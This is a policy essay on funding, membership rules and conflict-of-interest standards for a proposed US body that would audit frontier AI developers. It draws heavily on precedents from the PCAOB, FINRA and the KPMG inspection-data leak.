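Thomas proposes charging the companies that supply computing power and letting them pass the cost on to all their customers. Developers of foreign and open-weight models that run on American infrastructure would also contribute, and no single developer would have much leverage. The self-regulatory organisation would set its own budget, subject to the supervisor's approval. The law would set a minimum and maximum levy, as percentages of spending on computing, to prevent underfunding and unchecked growth.

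In the same invented example, a charge of 0.05% on $400 billion of spending on computing would raise the same $200 million. A developer that spent $20 billion on computing would bear at most $10 million of it. A levy this small would hardly affect anyone's decision to build a model.

With a fixed percentage, the overseer's income grows with the industry, but it may not match the work to be done. If computing spending doubled to $800 billion, the overseer would receive $400 million whether or not it had twice as much to do. If spending halved, its income would fall to $100 million, even though the models already in use would be just as risky. The PCAOB avoids both problems by setting its budget first and then dividing the cost among companies, so a stock market crash changes what each company pays without changing the board's income.

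Thomas's minimum and maximum would allow something similar, with the supervisor approving a budget and the rate adjusting to fit it. If the law set them at 0.03% and 0.08%, the overseer could raise between $120 million and $320 million on $400 billion of spending. On $800 billion, even the minimum would raise $240 million, more than the overseer spends now. Percentage limits therefore do little to restrain a budget during a boom. The law would also need a rule for surpluses, such as the PCAOB's escrow.

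A bigger difficulty is deciding who counts as a provider. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell computing power and also develop models. If a handful of cloud companies paid most of the levy, the auditing body would again have a dominant payer, which might be one of the companies under review. A developer that ran its models only in its own data centres would buy nothing from a provider, so the law would have to put a value on the computing it supplied to itself. Otherwise the levy would reward the largest developers for building their own data centres. The law would also have to decide whether customers that rent servers for unrelated work, such as a bank running its payroll, should help pay for AI safety.

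These problems look solvable, and a broad base is worth some trouble. The levy would spread the cost best if providers passed it on and if the law measured computing use by a developer's own models in the same way as use by its customers' models.

### Keeping industry money away from the standards

Anthropic has proposed pooling money to develop independent evaluators. The proposal is part of a framework it published in June 2026, which also covers standards, licensing and safeguards against developers who shop for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Developers could also fund the overseer through a pool. This would stop a developer from paying for one piece of work and not another, but if one of six developers supplied 40% of the money, the overseer would still know which one.

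*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) raises a more fundamental objection, that AI companies should never pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. It argues that "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence the process that sets the standards for those companies. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute.

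One proposal would split the work into three parts with separate finances. Neutral funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators could produce comparable results. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. For example, the research organisation RAND might contribute security expertise and the Center for Democracy & Technology knowledge of civil rights.

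Nguyen and colleagues would also put funding and access into the same agreement. A developer would commit money for several years, along with access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This is a useful addition to the test on withholding, because a developer that pays its levy in full can still severely impair an evaluation by refusing access to a model.

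There is a strong case for protecting the specifications, because an honest auditor who applies a weak standard will still approve a dangerous system. But the history of US accounting standards suggests protecting them with compulsory fees rather than neutral money. In 2002 the Financial Accounting Standards Board got most of its income from donations and sales of its publications. Audit firms and corporations made most of the donations and bought many of the publications, so, as the SEC pointed out, they could reduce the board's income while it was considering a rule they disliked. Congress authorised a compulsory fee on public companies, which have to follow the standards, and the PCAOB now collects it along with its own fee.

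So Congress kept using the companies' money but took away their power to withhold it. The precedent is imperfect because thousands of companies share that fee, whereas an AI levy might have six payers. But the likely sources of neutral money, Congress and private foundations, can stop paying. If they funded the specifications while a guaranteed levy funded everything else, the most important part of the system would have the least secure income. A compulsory levy with many payers seems safer than a yearly appropriation. Congress could also do what Nguyen and colleagues want by paying for the specifications several years in advance.

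### The complaint about overspending

The features that make a levy secure also make it easy to spend. Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, predicted in 2005 that the PCAOB's power to charge companies would lead to runaway budgets. Christina Ho, who served on the PCAOB's board for more than four years, argues in a 2026 article for the Cato Institute that this has happened. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, backed a legal challenge to the PCAOB's structure.

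Ho reports that the PCAOB's budget grew by 40% in four years. In 2025 it exceeded the budget of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, although the PCAOB oversees about 1,500 audit firms and the Commission oversees tens of thousands of participants in the derivatives market. An agency must persuade Congress to fund it, and a self-regulatory organisation must answer to the members who fund it. The PCAOB can instead charge more than 8,400 public companies, and Ho sees no natural limit on its budget. Ho considers the SEC's approval an ineffective check, since the SEC agreed to the increases every year.

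SEC officials disagreed at the time. When the SEC approved the 2025 budget of $399.7 million, its chief accountant, Paul Munter, said he was confident that the board would remain a "diligent and responsible steward" of the fees. His assessment was not independent, since his own agency had approved the spending. In the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, a board member likewise defended the organization as a cost-effective way to protect investors, while voting for a smaller budget.

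The numbers support part of Ho's complaint. Growth of 40% is large for a body whose basic task did not change, and even after a 9.4% cut, the 2026 budget is about 27% above its level before that growth. The comparison with the derivatives regulator is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could equally mean that Congress underfunds that agency.

Wallison's figures on cost per employee are also out of date. Ho reports that Wallison found the PCAOB spent over $500,000 per employee in 2004, against $200,000 at the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor. The PCAOB was new then and had start-up costs. Its 2026 budget works out at about $443,000 for each of the 817 people it expects to employ at the end of the year, which is less than in 2004 even before adjusting for inflation. A steady rise in the cost of each employee therefore doesn't explain the recent growth.

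The 2026 cut is also evidence that the SEC can limit the board's budget. The board plans to cut 47 positions, and it reduced the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. The fee fell by 18.4%. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that the fee "functions as a tax" and called the SEC's oversight a crucial check on the board. But the SEC approved the increases under one chairman and welcomed the cut under another, so the strength of this check seems to depend heavily on who runs the SEC. A chairman could also use the check for political ends.

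Ho would prefer that Congress move the PCAOB's work into the SEC and pay for it through appropriations. That would give elected politicians a yearly say over the cost, but it would also expose inspections to government shutdowns. Congress could instead keep the compulsory fee and limit the budget's growth unless the supervisor publishes its reasons for a larger increase. An AI overseer would probably need that exception often in its early years, because the number of systems it had to examine might double from one budget to the next.

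## Membership as a condition of market access

A levy is compulsory only if companies cannot leave, or decline to join, the body that charges it. Lawmakers can prevent both with a market-access condition, which bars a firm from selling its product or service unless it belongs to the body or registers with it. In AI, the condition could apply to auditors or to developers, and the body would have very different powers in each case.

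### Binding auditors or binding developers

An auditor condition makes an audit count only if the auditor belongs to the body. If an auditor overlooked a developer's unmonitored cluster of machines, the body could expel the auditor and the developer would have to hire another, but the developer would have no obligations to the body. A developer condition bars a developer from selling its models unless it belongs to the body. The body could then demand records about the cluster from the developer and, as a last resort, stop its sales.

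Making membership a condition for auditors has little effect unless someone is required to buy audits. US securities law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, so when an auditor loses its standing, its clients must take their business to another one. California has a registry of AI auditors but does not require developers to buy audits.

Weaker conditions put pressure on firms without closing the market to them:

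| Condition | Who imposes it | What a firm loses by staying out | Who can ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional-body rule | An association, on its own members | Membership of the association | Anyone willing to resign |
| Procurement condition | A government or other large customer | That customer's contracts | Developers with enough other customers |
| Insurance term | An insurer | Cover, or a lower premium | Developers that can bear their own losses |

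*The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation* (Williams, 2021) reports that about 600 American audit firms with public company clients had not joined the voluntary SEC Practice Section at the start of 1980. From 1990, the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, required any of its members who audited public companies to join. The section grew from 519 firms in 1989 to 1,257 in 1995, when it covered 97% of public company audits. Some firms resigned from the AICPA to avoid joining.

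A professional body can come close to full coverage if its members value belonging to it. AI auditors have no professional association with the AICPA's standing, and the threat of expulsion from a new one would not deter anyone. A procurement condition, which Thomas would use until Congress acts, is a more promising way to reach developers that want federal contracts. An insurance term would work best if the law also required developers to carry insurance.

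### The PAB proposal's double lock

The SEC's *Framework for Enhancing the Quality of Financial Information* (2002) would have required both auditors and the companies they audited to join a planned Public Accountability Board (PAB). The SEC would not have recognised an accountant as independent of a client, or as a certified public accountant, unless the accountant was a PAB member in good standing. A company's accounts would not have complied with SEC rules unless the company was an adjunct member. Without compliant accounts, a company cannot properly file its annual report or sell securities to the public.

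The SEC included companies because they hold much of the evidence about their auditors. If a finance director had talked an auditor out of a warning, the emails might be on the company's servers and nowhere in the auditor's files. The AICPA's disciplinary process had lacked access to such evidence because it relied on what accountants were willing to provide. The PAB would have had no way to compel evidence from outsiders, so the SEC planned to make each company agree to be bound by the board's rules as a condition of filing its accounts.

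An adjunct member had to pay its fees, hand over the documents the board requested, and make its managers available to testify. It only had to use its "best efforts" to make other employees and agents available, because the SEC did not want a public company's standing to depend on one employee who refused to talk. An AI auditing body could adopt the same rule. A developer would then have to make its head of security available to answer questions about an unmonitored cluster, but would not lose market access because one engineer refused to talk.

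The SEC also tried to stop auditors and companies from evading the membership requirement. Both had to stay in good standing throughout the engagement, so a company could not refuse to cooperate for six months and then rejoin just before filing its accounts. The engagement began when the auditor signed the contract or started work, and lasted until either party told the SEC it had ended. If several boards existed, each had to honour the others' sanctions, so an auditor suspended by one could not move to another. The same rule would be useful in AI if competing private bodies issued the licences.

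The SEC asked whether the required public warning should come 90 days before an auditor lost its standing with the board, to protect the auditor's clients. An auditor or company could raise legal objections to a request for evidence before losing its standing, and could appeal to the SEC afterwards. But the penalty would stay in force during the appeal unless the SEC suspended it, so a successful appeal might come too late to protect the auditor's clients.

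In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress kept the condition on auditors but dropped the one on companies, which help pay for the PCAOB but do not join it. If the PCAOB needs a company's documents for an investigation, it can ask the SEC to subpoena them. Adjunct membership was meant to serve the same purpose. Congress could give an AI auditing body the same power. A body that the White House Accord's signatories set up themselves would not have it, so it would need a contract requiring each developer to hand over evidence about its auditor.

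### What registration did to small auditors

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm may not prepare or issue an audit report on a public company, or play a substantial part in one, unless it has registered with the PCAOB. The Act requires applicants to promise to cooperate with requests for documents and testimony, and to obtain the same promise from their staff. In 2007 the SEC enforced the rule by charging 69 audit firms and partners over audit reports that unregistered firms had issued.

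In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients each left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). The firms that left were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and those that had been reviewed or inspected had received worse reports. Their former clients were then more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the coming year. DeFond and Lennox conclude that PCAOB inspections improved audits by giving weak auditors a reason to leave.

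Part of this evidence is close to circular. A firm that avoided peer review probably disliked oversight, so it would be likely to leave when oversight became compulsory, even if it was competent. The finding on going-concern opinions is better evidence because it concerns what auditors told investors. Fargher, Jiang and Yu tested the same conclusion in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation* using two other measures: whether clients later had to correct their accounts, and how far their reported profits departed from a statistical model's predictions. They did not find that the departing firms were worse on these measures than the small firms that replaced them. The new regime fairly clearly drove out auditors who had avoided scrutiny, but the evidence that it drove out bad auditors is much weaker.

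Registration does not fully explain why small audit firms left the public-company market. *Local and Regional Audit Firms and the Market for SEC Audits* found 47 such firms that disclosed in 2002 and 2003 that they were giving up all their SEC audits, compared with eight in the two years before. Partners at these firms mainly cited the stricter oversight they expected from the PCAOB, the rising cost of liability insurance, and closer scrutiny of public companies. Only the first was a direct result of the new board. Most of these firms probably had to decide, when it was time to register, whether a few public clients were still worth the trouble.

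### A low bar for the firms that stayed

Williams, who spent 15 years as a deputy director at the PCAOB, makes almost the opposite complaint. Registration may have discouraged many firms from applying, but the board rejected hardly any applicants. It refused 46 applications between 2003 and 2021, 36 of them from firms that had already done audit work requiring registration. Others had failed to pay fees or file reports. The refusals therefore mainly punished administrative violations and had little to do with whether firms could audit well.

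According to the PCAOB's report for 2019, 1,796 firms were registered, but only 597 of them audited public companies. Some of the others audited securities brokers, which the board also oversees. But in 2021, 866 registered firms reported issuing no audit reports for public companies or brokers. The board does not inspect such firms, but they can still tell customers that they are registered with a federal audit regulator, which customers could easily mistake for a sign of quality.

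One of Williams's examples is HLB Mann Judd, an Australian firm that registered with the PCAOB in February 2015 in order to audit an energy company. The company's previous auditor, PwC, had resigned because unpaid fees had compromised its independence. The application form had no question about HLB's experience with US public company audits. HLB then issued reports on six years of the company's accounts. PCAOB inspectors reviewed its work in 2018. The board revoked HLB's registration in June 2020, more than five years after granting it, partly because the firm had not considered whether it was competent to do the job.

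Williams would require applicants to demonstrate experience or specialised training, and rejects admitting every applicant for the sake of competition. Research that Williams cites, based on confidential PCAOB data, provides some support for this position. It found that first-time auditors of public companies spent less time on their audits, did lower-quality work, and were more likely to face enforcement later.

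The drawback of requiring long experience is that nearly all AI auditors are first-time auditors, so the rule would restrict the market to the few groups that developers have already given access. An AI body could instead register newcomers provisionally and check their first audit before anyone relied on it. Kathleen Hamm, a former PCAOB board member, similarly suggested that the board examine an applicant's quality controls and have the applicant fix any defects before its first public company audit.

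### The argument for binding developers

If the law requires only auditors to be members, a developer can still ignore whatever its auditor finds. Whether the law should also bind developers depends on how well a voluntary body would work without legal power over them.

Members of a voluntary body can leave, so it has to keep its demands low enough that they prefer to stay. Williams recounts that the SEC Practice Section, in its early years, cut its dues, reduced the insurance its members had to carry, and stopped requiring them to name their public clients, hoping to attract firms that had refused to join. An AI body that started asking about unmonitored clusters might soon come under pressure to reduce its demands.

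Developers who stay out can also gain an advantage over those who join. If members submit each model for review up to 30 days before release, as Hassabis proposes, a rival outside the body can release a similar model weeks earlier and spend nothing on review. Membership could attract customers, as clean peer reviews did for audit firms, and Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry significant prestige. But most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers, so customers will pay less for safety than it is worth to society, and prestige is unlikely to make up the difference.

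Expulsion also needs to have practical consequences. Accountants expelled from the AICPA could keep practising, so expulsion was mostly an embarrassment. A developer that would lose only the right to call itself a member could accept expulsion as an easy way to avoid fixing its monitoring.

Together these points make a strong case for legal compulsion, but the law does not have to require membership. The FRONTIER Act would place duties directly on developers and fine those that broke them, with no body to join. However, a rich developer may prefer to pay a fine rather than comply, but it could not easily tolerate losing its sales.

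A test before public release would miss models that a developer uses only internally. If the law instead required the developer to stay in good standing with the auditing body, the body could threaten sales of the developer's other models until the developer fixed its monitoring of the internal ones. Both rules, like the FRONTIER Act's revenue tests, would do little about a well-funded research company with no products.

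### Who draws the line

Established companies have an interest in which developers the membership condition covers. Suppose compliance costs each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of spending for a developer that spends $10 billion, but 20% for a start-up that spends $100 million. A large developer might therefore support a low threshold for required membership that would burden its smaller rivals, and could present its support as concern for safety.

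Thomas would cover any entity with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The government supervisor could change this threshold, with the SRO only advising, and could also designate individual companies that had clearly organized themselves to avoid the rules. Thomas wants start-ups that build such models to be members so that they have a say, and argues that participation costs little compared with computing. That is probably true for a start-up that trains a frontier model from scratch.

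Hassabis would let the standards body define which developers are covered by setting thresholds on a series of benchmarks and updating them regularly. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt. Benchmarks measure a model's capabilities more directly than training compute does, so they could catch a dangerous model that was cheap to train. But a body that gets most of its money from industry would be choosing which companies to regulate. The body's experts could instead propose the benchmarks for the supervisor to approve.

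### Antitrust law

A private body that can shut a company out of the market also creates an antitrust problem, particularly before Congress has authorised it. If the Accord's signatories agreed to deny cloud services to any developer that refused to join, a court might well treat the agreement as an illegal boycott.

The Supreme Court has ruled against self-regulators in two comparable disputes. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private wire connections to a nonmember broker without giving the broker reasons or a hearing. In a 2015 case, practising dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board, which had driven cheaper competitors out of the teeth-whitening business. The Court denied the board immunity from antitrust law because the state did not actively supervise it.

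An AI body could exclude developers more safely if a statute authorised it to do so, it held a proper hearing first, and its supervisor really examined the decision. An AI law could also copy a safeguard from the PAB proposal, under which the SEC could cancel a sanction that placed an unnecessary burden on competition. The antitrust exception that Thomas proposes for cooperation on safety should be narrow. Developers need to be able to share a test for dangerous behaviour, but they do not need to discuss prices or agree on which customers to refuse.

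### Too few auditors and too severe a penalty

A market-access condition can do a lot of damage when there are few audit firms to choose from. Large US companies already have little choice. In a GAO survey a few years after Sarbanes-Oxley, 82% of the largest public companies said they had three or fewer firms to choose from, and about 60% thought there was too little competition.

Registration does not seem to be the main cause of the auditor shortage. Most of the small companies in the survey were satisfied with their choice of auditors, even though small auditors had been leaving. The four largest firms' share of companies with revenue below $100 million fell from 44% in 2002 to 22% in 2006. The shortage is worst among the firms able to audit a multinational, and it worsened in 2002 because Arthur Andersen collapsed.

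If the law let a developer sell only after an audit by a registered auditor, a shortage of auditors would delay its models even when it had done nothing wrong. The body would then be tempted to register weak auditors to shorten the wait. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by starting with the largest developers, or by letting the body's own staff do an audit when no registered firm was available.

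The shortage also makes expulsion hard to use. Andersen gave up auditing public companies in August 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in the Enron case. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all its staff. Also in 2005, KPMG, one of the four remaining large firms, admitted to wrongdoing over illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors accepted $456 million and outside monitoring in return for not pursuing a conviction, and the attorney general said that convicting a firm can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy.

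A body that could only expel a frontier developer would face the same dilemma. Hospitals and government departments might depend on the developer's models, and everyone involved would know how reluctant the body was to switch them off. The PAB would have had a range of lighter penalties:

- fines and public censure;
- an order to correct a weakness;
- removal from a single audit;
- suspension for a period.

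On a comparable scale for developers, the body could first order a developer to extend monitoring to the missing cluster, then block the release of its next model, and then stop its sales to new customers. Existing customers could keep using a model that was not itself dangerous. These steps would hurt the developer considerably, and the body might actually be willing to take them.

### From voluntary review to a required pass

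Hassabis has a good reason to wait until the tests have been shown to work before making a pass compulsory, since a bad test could block harmless models and approve dangerous ones. But he does not specify who would decide that the tests were ready, or by when. Developers would help design the early tests, so a developer that preferred the voluntary stage could prolong it by finding fault with them. Thomas notes that Hassabis wanted the body to be operating before the end of 2026, which would set a start date for the voluntary stage but no end date.

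The SEC faced a similar choice in 2002. It considered making the rules binding either 90 days after it had recognised a PAB or on a fixed date, and thought a fixed date would encourage prospective boards to apply promptly. A fixed date would have a similar advantage in AI. For instance, Congress could make the pass compulsory 18 months after the body opened, unless the supervisor published a finding that the tests were still unreliable. Developers would then have a reason to help improve the tests, because withholding help would not delay the deadline.

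Thomas would make the rules binding on all frontier developers, including foreign ones, as soon as Congress passed the law, but foreign developers would have no votes or board seats. Thomas argues that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for the US market. Foreign companies already list their shares on US exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

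This is a reasonable basis for denying votes, but it leaves a foreign developer subject to rules that its American competitors helped to draft. Those competitors might favour a requirement that was easy for them and nearly impossible for a company abroad. The foreign developer's main protection would be the supervisor's review of each rule, but a supervisor in Washington might not be very sympathetic. Other governments could treat American developers the same way. Google's long-term answer, which Thomas endorses, is for each country to test its own developers and accept the other countries' approvals.

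Whether foreign developers would comply is also uncertain. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that access to the US market is the only incentive Hassabis offers them, and that China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries.

Financial auditing offers some evidence of how well that incentive works. The PAB proposal would have exempted foreign accountants. Sarbanes-Oxley covered them, but the PCAOB let foreign firms register without promising to hand over documents if the promise might break their home country's law. Williams explains that this left the board unable to oversee registered firms in China for years. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban US trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years. In 2022, with well over 100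 Chinese companies at risk of a trading ban, China gave the PCAOB's inspectors full access for the first time.

Years of requests to the auditors and their government had failed. The threat probably worked because it applied to companies that wanted American investors' money. For AI, the equivalent would be placing the condition on whichever company in the supply chain most needs the US market, which for a foreign model may not be the developer.

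### A foreign open-weight model on an American cloud

Suppose a foreign developer trains a model that exceeds the threshold and publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. An American cloud company offers the model to business customers, who pay for each use. The developer has no US office and earns nothing from the service.

An auditor condition would have no effect here, because nobody has hired an auditor. Requiring the developer to join before it sells would have little effect, because it sells nothing in the US. Hassabis would apply the standards body's tests to frontier models regardless of their country of origin or whether their weights were public. But he does not say who would submit this model, and the developer would have no obvious reason to share it 30 days before release.

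Thomas would put the burden on the cloud company, which could offer an open-weight model only if it was on a registry of models that had passed the supervisor's publicly funded tests. The company would also have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. For a foreign model whose weights were secret, the law would bar cloud hosts and resellers from providing access until the SRO had certified the version offered in the US.

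Suppose the model fails because it readily helps users write software for cyberattacks. The cloud company could add a filter that blocks such requests and pay for a new test. If the filtered version passed, business customers could use it, and the cloud company would have to keep the filter running. This result is sensible because the cloud company controls the service and has much to lose in the US.

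The arrangement works less well if a customer rents bare machines from the same cloud company and loads the weights itself. The customer then deploys the model, so the filter no longer applies. The cloud company may not know what is running on its machines, and could find out only by inspecting its customers' private work. A more workable rule would make the customer responsible for checking the registry and require the cloud company to act only when it learned of a breach.

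Somebody could also download the weights to a private computer. Thomas accepts that no scheme will stop a determined user, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. That may well be true of the use, but the risk is harder to judge. A person planning a cyberattack has a strong reason to avoid a registered service, and a few such people could do much of the harm.

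A foreign model that passed would still have had a narrower check than an American one. Thomas's SRO would audit its members at every stage of development, whereas the registry would test only the published model. If the foreign developer had left a cluster unmonitored while building its next model, the supervisor would have no way of knowing. The developer would also avoid the cost of those audits, so American members could still complain that it was undercutting them. The supervisor could narrow the gap by testing open-weight models more thoroughly, or by listing a model only for a limited time unless its developer agreed to an audit. But a developer that earns nothing from the American service may not care whether its model stays on the list.

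## What counts as a disqualifying professional tie

An auditing body that can shut a developer out of the American market needs people who understand frontier AI, but many of these people have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to join one. The body's rules have to specify which of these ties disqualify someone from judging a case. Whether a disqualified person sits out one case or every disciplinary vote is a separate decision.

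A member of a panel ruling on Developer A could be tied to it by a past or present job, a fee, shares, a client relationship, a relative with any of these ties, or the hope of a job there. A member who owns shares loses money if A does badly. A former employee may trust old colleagues too readily, even with no money at stake. A member who wants to work at A has a reason to please it now.

A definition also has to cover how recent the tie is, how large it is, and who it is with. A job that ended last month probably matters more than one that ended ten years ago, and half a person's income matters more than a single speaking fee. A tie to a competitor can matter too, since the competitor may gain if the panel punishes the developer being audited.

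### The accounting rules

The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* gives the PCAOB a board of five, of whom exactly two must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two is the chair, the chair must not have practised as an accountant for at least five years before the appointment. The rule allows people from the industry to serve, and in 2026 a retired partner of a Big Four audit firm became chair, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*.

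This rule depends only on whether a person holds a licence, so a lawyer who had spent 20 years defending audit firms could take one of the other three seats. AI engineers have no equivalent licence, so an AI law would need a different criterion, such as past employment by a frontier developer.

The Act also bars board members from sharing in an audit firm's profits or taking payments from one, except fixed retirement payments. A fixed pension is less worrying than a profit share because a ruling against the firm normally doesn't change it. The PCAOB's *Ethics Code* (2003) extends the ban to members' spouses and dependants, and forbids board members and staff to hold any financial interest in an audit firm.

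The rules on past jobs are milder. For the first 12 months after joining, board members and professional staff may not take part in decisions likely to have a material effect on an employer, business partner or client they left within the previous five years. This restriction lasts the same time whether someone left an audit firm one day or four years before joining, but it doesn't apply to someone who left six years before. A broader rule requires people to step aside whenever a reasonable person would think that a financial or personal interest might affect their objectivity.

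The code also covers future jobs. Anyone negotiating a job with an audit firm must disclose the talks and withdraw from matters directly affecting that firm. People who leave may not represent anyone before the board for a year, and may never do so on a specific case they worked on substantially. But a former inspector can join an audit firm and work on its audits immediately, because the code does not count that as representing the firm. The board can waive any of the code's rules unless another law forbids it, but must publish the waiver.

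### Public and industry governors at FINRA

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, sorts its governors into categories that include industry and public. FINRA's *ARTICLE I DEFINITIONS* defines an industry governor mainly as someone who has been an officer, employee, controlling person or non-independent director of a broker within the past year. Someone who has worked or consulted for a self-regulatory organisation within that year also counts. A public governor is someone who is not an industry governor and has no "material business relationship" with a broker or a self-regulatory organisation.

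So a broker's chief executive could retire, wait 13 months and join the board to represent the public. Stoltmann and Edwards, in *FINRA Governance Review*, complain that the by-laws never define "material". Their main example is William Heyman, who became FINRA's chairman in 2017 while holding a public seat. Heyman had spent much of his career at Wall Street firms, and FINRA's predecessor first classed him as an industry governor. It reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and as public in 2006, although he worked for the insurer Travelers throughout. He also sat on the board of a bank that owned a FINRA member. The reclassification is hard to defend, although the review was published by an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers and who therefore have an interest in who governs FINRA.

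A numerical threshold would leave less room for argument. Nasdaq's by-laws use 20% of revenue as one threshold for deciding whether professional services to people at brokerages make someone an industry member. For consulting work done for Nasdaq or FINRA, the look-back period is three years instead of one. A percentage can still miss large sums, since 10% of a wealthy consultant's income may be more than most people earn.

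### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

The most serious known abuse of professional ties at the PCAOB involved jobs that its staff had taken or wanted. Inspectors found deficiencies in nearly half of the audits they examined in 2013 by KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018). KPMG responded partly by recruiting from the PCAOB.

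Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect KPMG for the PCAOB, left the regulator to become a KPMG partner in spring 2015. His pay rose from about $240,000 to $525,000, according to *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an account by the watchdog group POGO that draws on trial testimony. He took confidential files with him. Sweet testified that on his second day David Middendorf, a senior partner, told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Two days later, Sweet gave another partner, Thomas Whittle, a list of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Middendorf testified that he had asked Sweet to share only what he was allowed to share.

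Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector who wanted to follow Sweet to KPMG, emailed him confidential information. Sweet said that she also asked him whether to report a possible problem in a KPMG audit, and that he advised her not to. She joined KPMG later that year, and her former colleague Jeffrey Wada then became the source of confidential information. On 28 March 2016 Holder told Sweet that Wada had given her the names of the banks whose audits the PCAOB would inspect. KPMG reworked the files for at least seven bank audits, and its inspection results improved substantially.

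In January 2017 Wada gave Holder a preliminary list for the new year and emailed her his résumé, writing that he was "trying to sell myself to KPMG". Weeks later he read her the complete list over the phone. The scheme ended that February, when Sweet warned some audit teams that inspectors were coming and one auditor reported it.

On 22 January 2018 the SEC and federal prosecutors announced charges against Sweet, Holder, Wada, Middendorf, Whittle and another KPMG partner, David Britt. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in March 2019, and the other four pleaded guilty. In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant. The settlement also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Judges sentenced Holder to eight months in prison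 that August, Middendorf to a year and a day in September, and Wada to nine months in October, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB later brought a case against the former head of KPMG's audit practice for failing to supervise, as Mondaq's *The PCAOB Brings First Failure-to-Supervise Case* reports.

Most of the criminal cases later failed. After a 2022 appeals court decision in another case, prosecutors conceded that they had not proved the inspection plans were "property", as the wire fraud law requires. On 5 December 2023 the appeals court sent the Middendorf and Wada cases back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). A judge vacated Britt's guilty plea in January 2024. Law360's *USA v. Middendorf et al* (2018) records that the convictions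 of another former KPMG executive and a former PCAOB employee were vacated the next month. An AI law could avoid this problem by making leaks of the auditing body's inspection plans a specific crime.

The PCAOB's code already banned such leaks, but its rule on future jobs applies too late. The rule counts an interview or a discussion of an offer as negotiating, but Holder had only told a departing colleague that she would love to join KPMG. An AI auditing body could require staff to report any approach to a particular developer about a job, and take them off that developer's inspections from then on.

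After discovering the leak, the PCAOB banned senior staff for one year from seeking jobs at firms they inspect (Haggerty, 2018, *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak*). A new chairman was already reviewing the ban by January 2018. A cooling-off period, meaning a compulsory gap between two jobs, gives inside knowledge time to go out of date. Whittle told Sweet that he was most valuable on his first day, because his knowledge of the PCAOB would become outdated. A year's delay would have made the list Sweet brought with him nearly worthless, but it would not have stopped his friends at the PCAOB from sending new ones.

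### What researchers have found about people who switch sides

Former employees can be lenient when their old employer's work is under review, even if they have made no corrupt deal. The SEC's own accountants review companies' financial statements, and most of them used to work for a Big Four firm, so they sometimes review statements that their old employer audited. Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, examined more than 19,000 of these reviews, using the job histories of over 250 accountants. When a company's statements contained an error that it later corrected, teams with a tie to the auditor were about 30% less likely to catch it. They also made fewer comments and pushed back less on companies' answers.

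Toynbee points out in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that the reviewers had nothing to gain financially, so making them sell their shares would not have helped. They also were not judging their old firm directly. The same thing might happen in AI if a former METR researcher reviewed a developer that METR had approved.

The effect faded over time but could last several years, while the SEC restricted these connections only in an accountant's first year. For comparison, McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* notes that the American Accounting Association bars people from reviewing work from their former institution for five years. The study did not assign reviewers at random, and not every such tie does harm. A summary from the American Accounting Association calls the wider research on companies' ties to their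 auditors mixed, and reports reassuring results on former audit partners who sit on the audit committees of their old firm's clients.

Movement in the other direction, from regulator to audit firm, spreads expertise. Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024), in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?*, found that when large audit firms hired former PCAOB employees, their clients had to correct their accounts less often. The firms' opinions on high-risk clients' internal controls also became more accurate. Maex explains in George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) that people who have inspected many firms see which methods work, whereas a partner may spend a whole career learning only one firm's approach.

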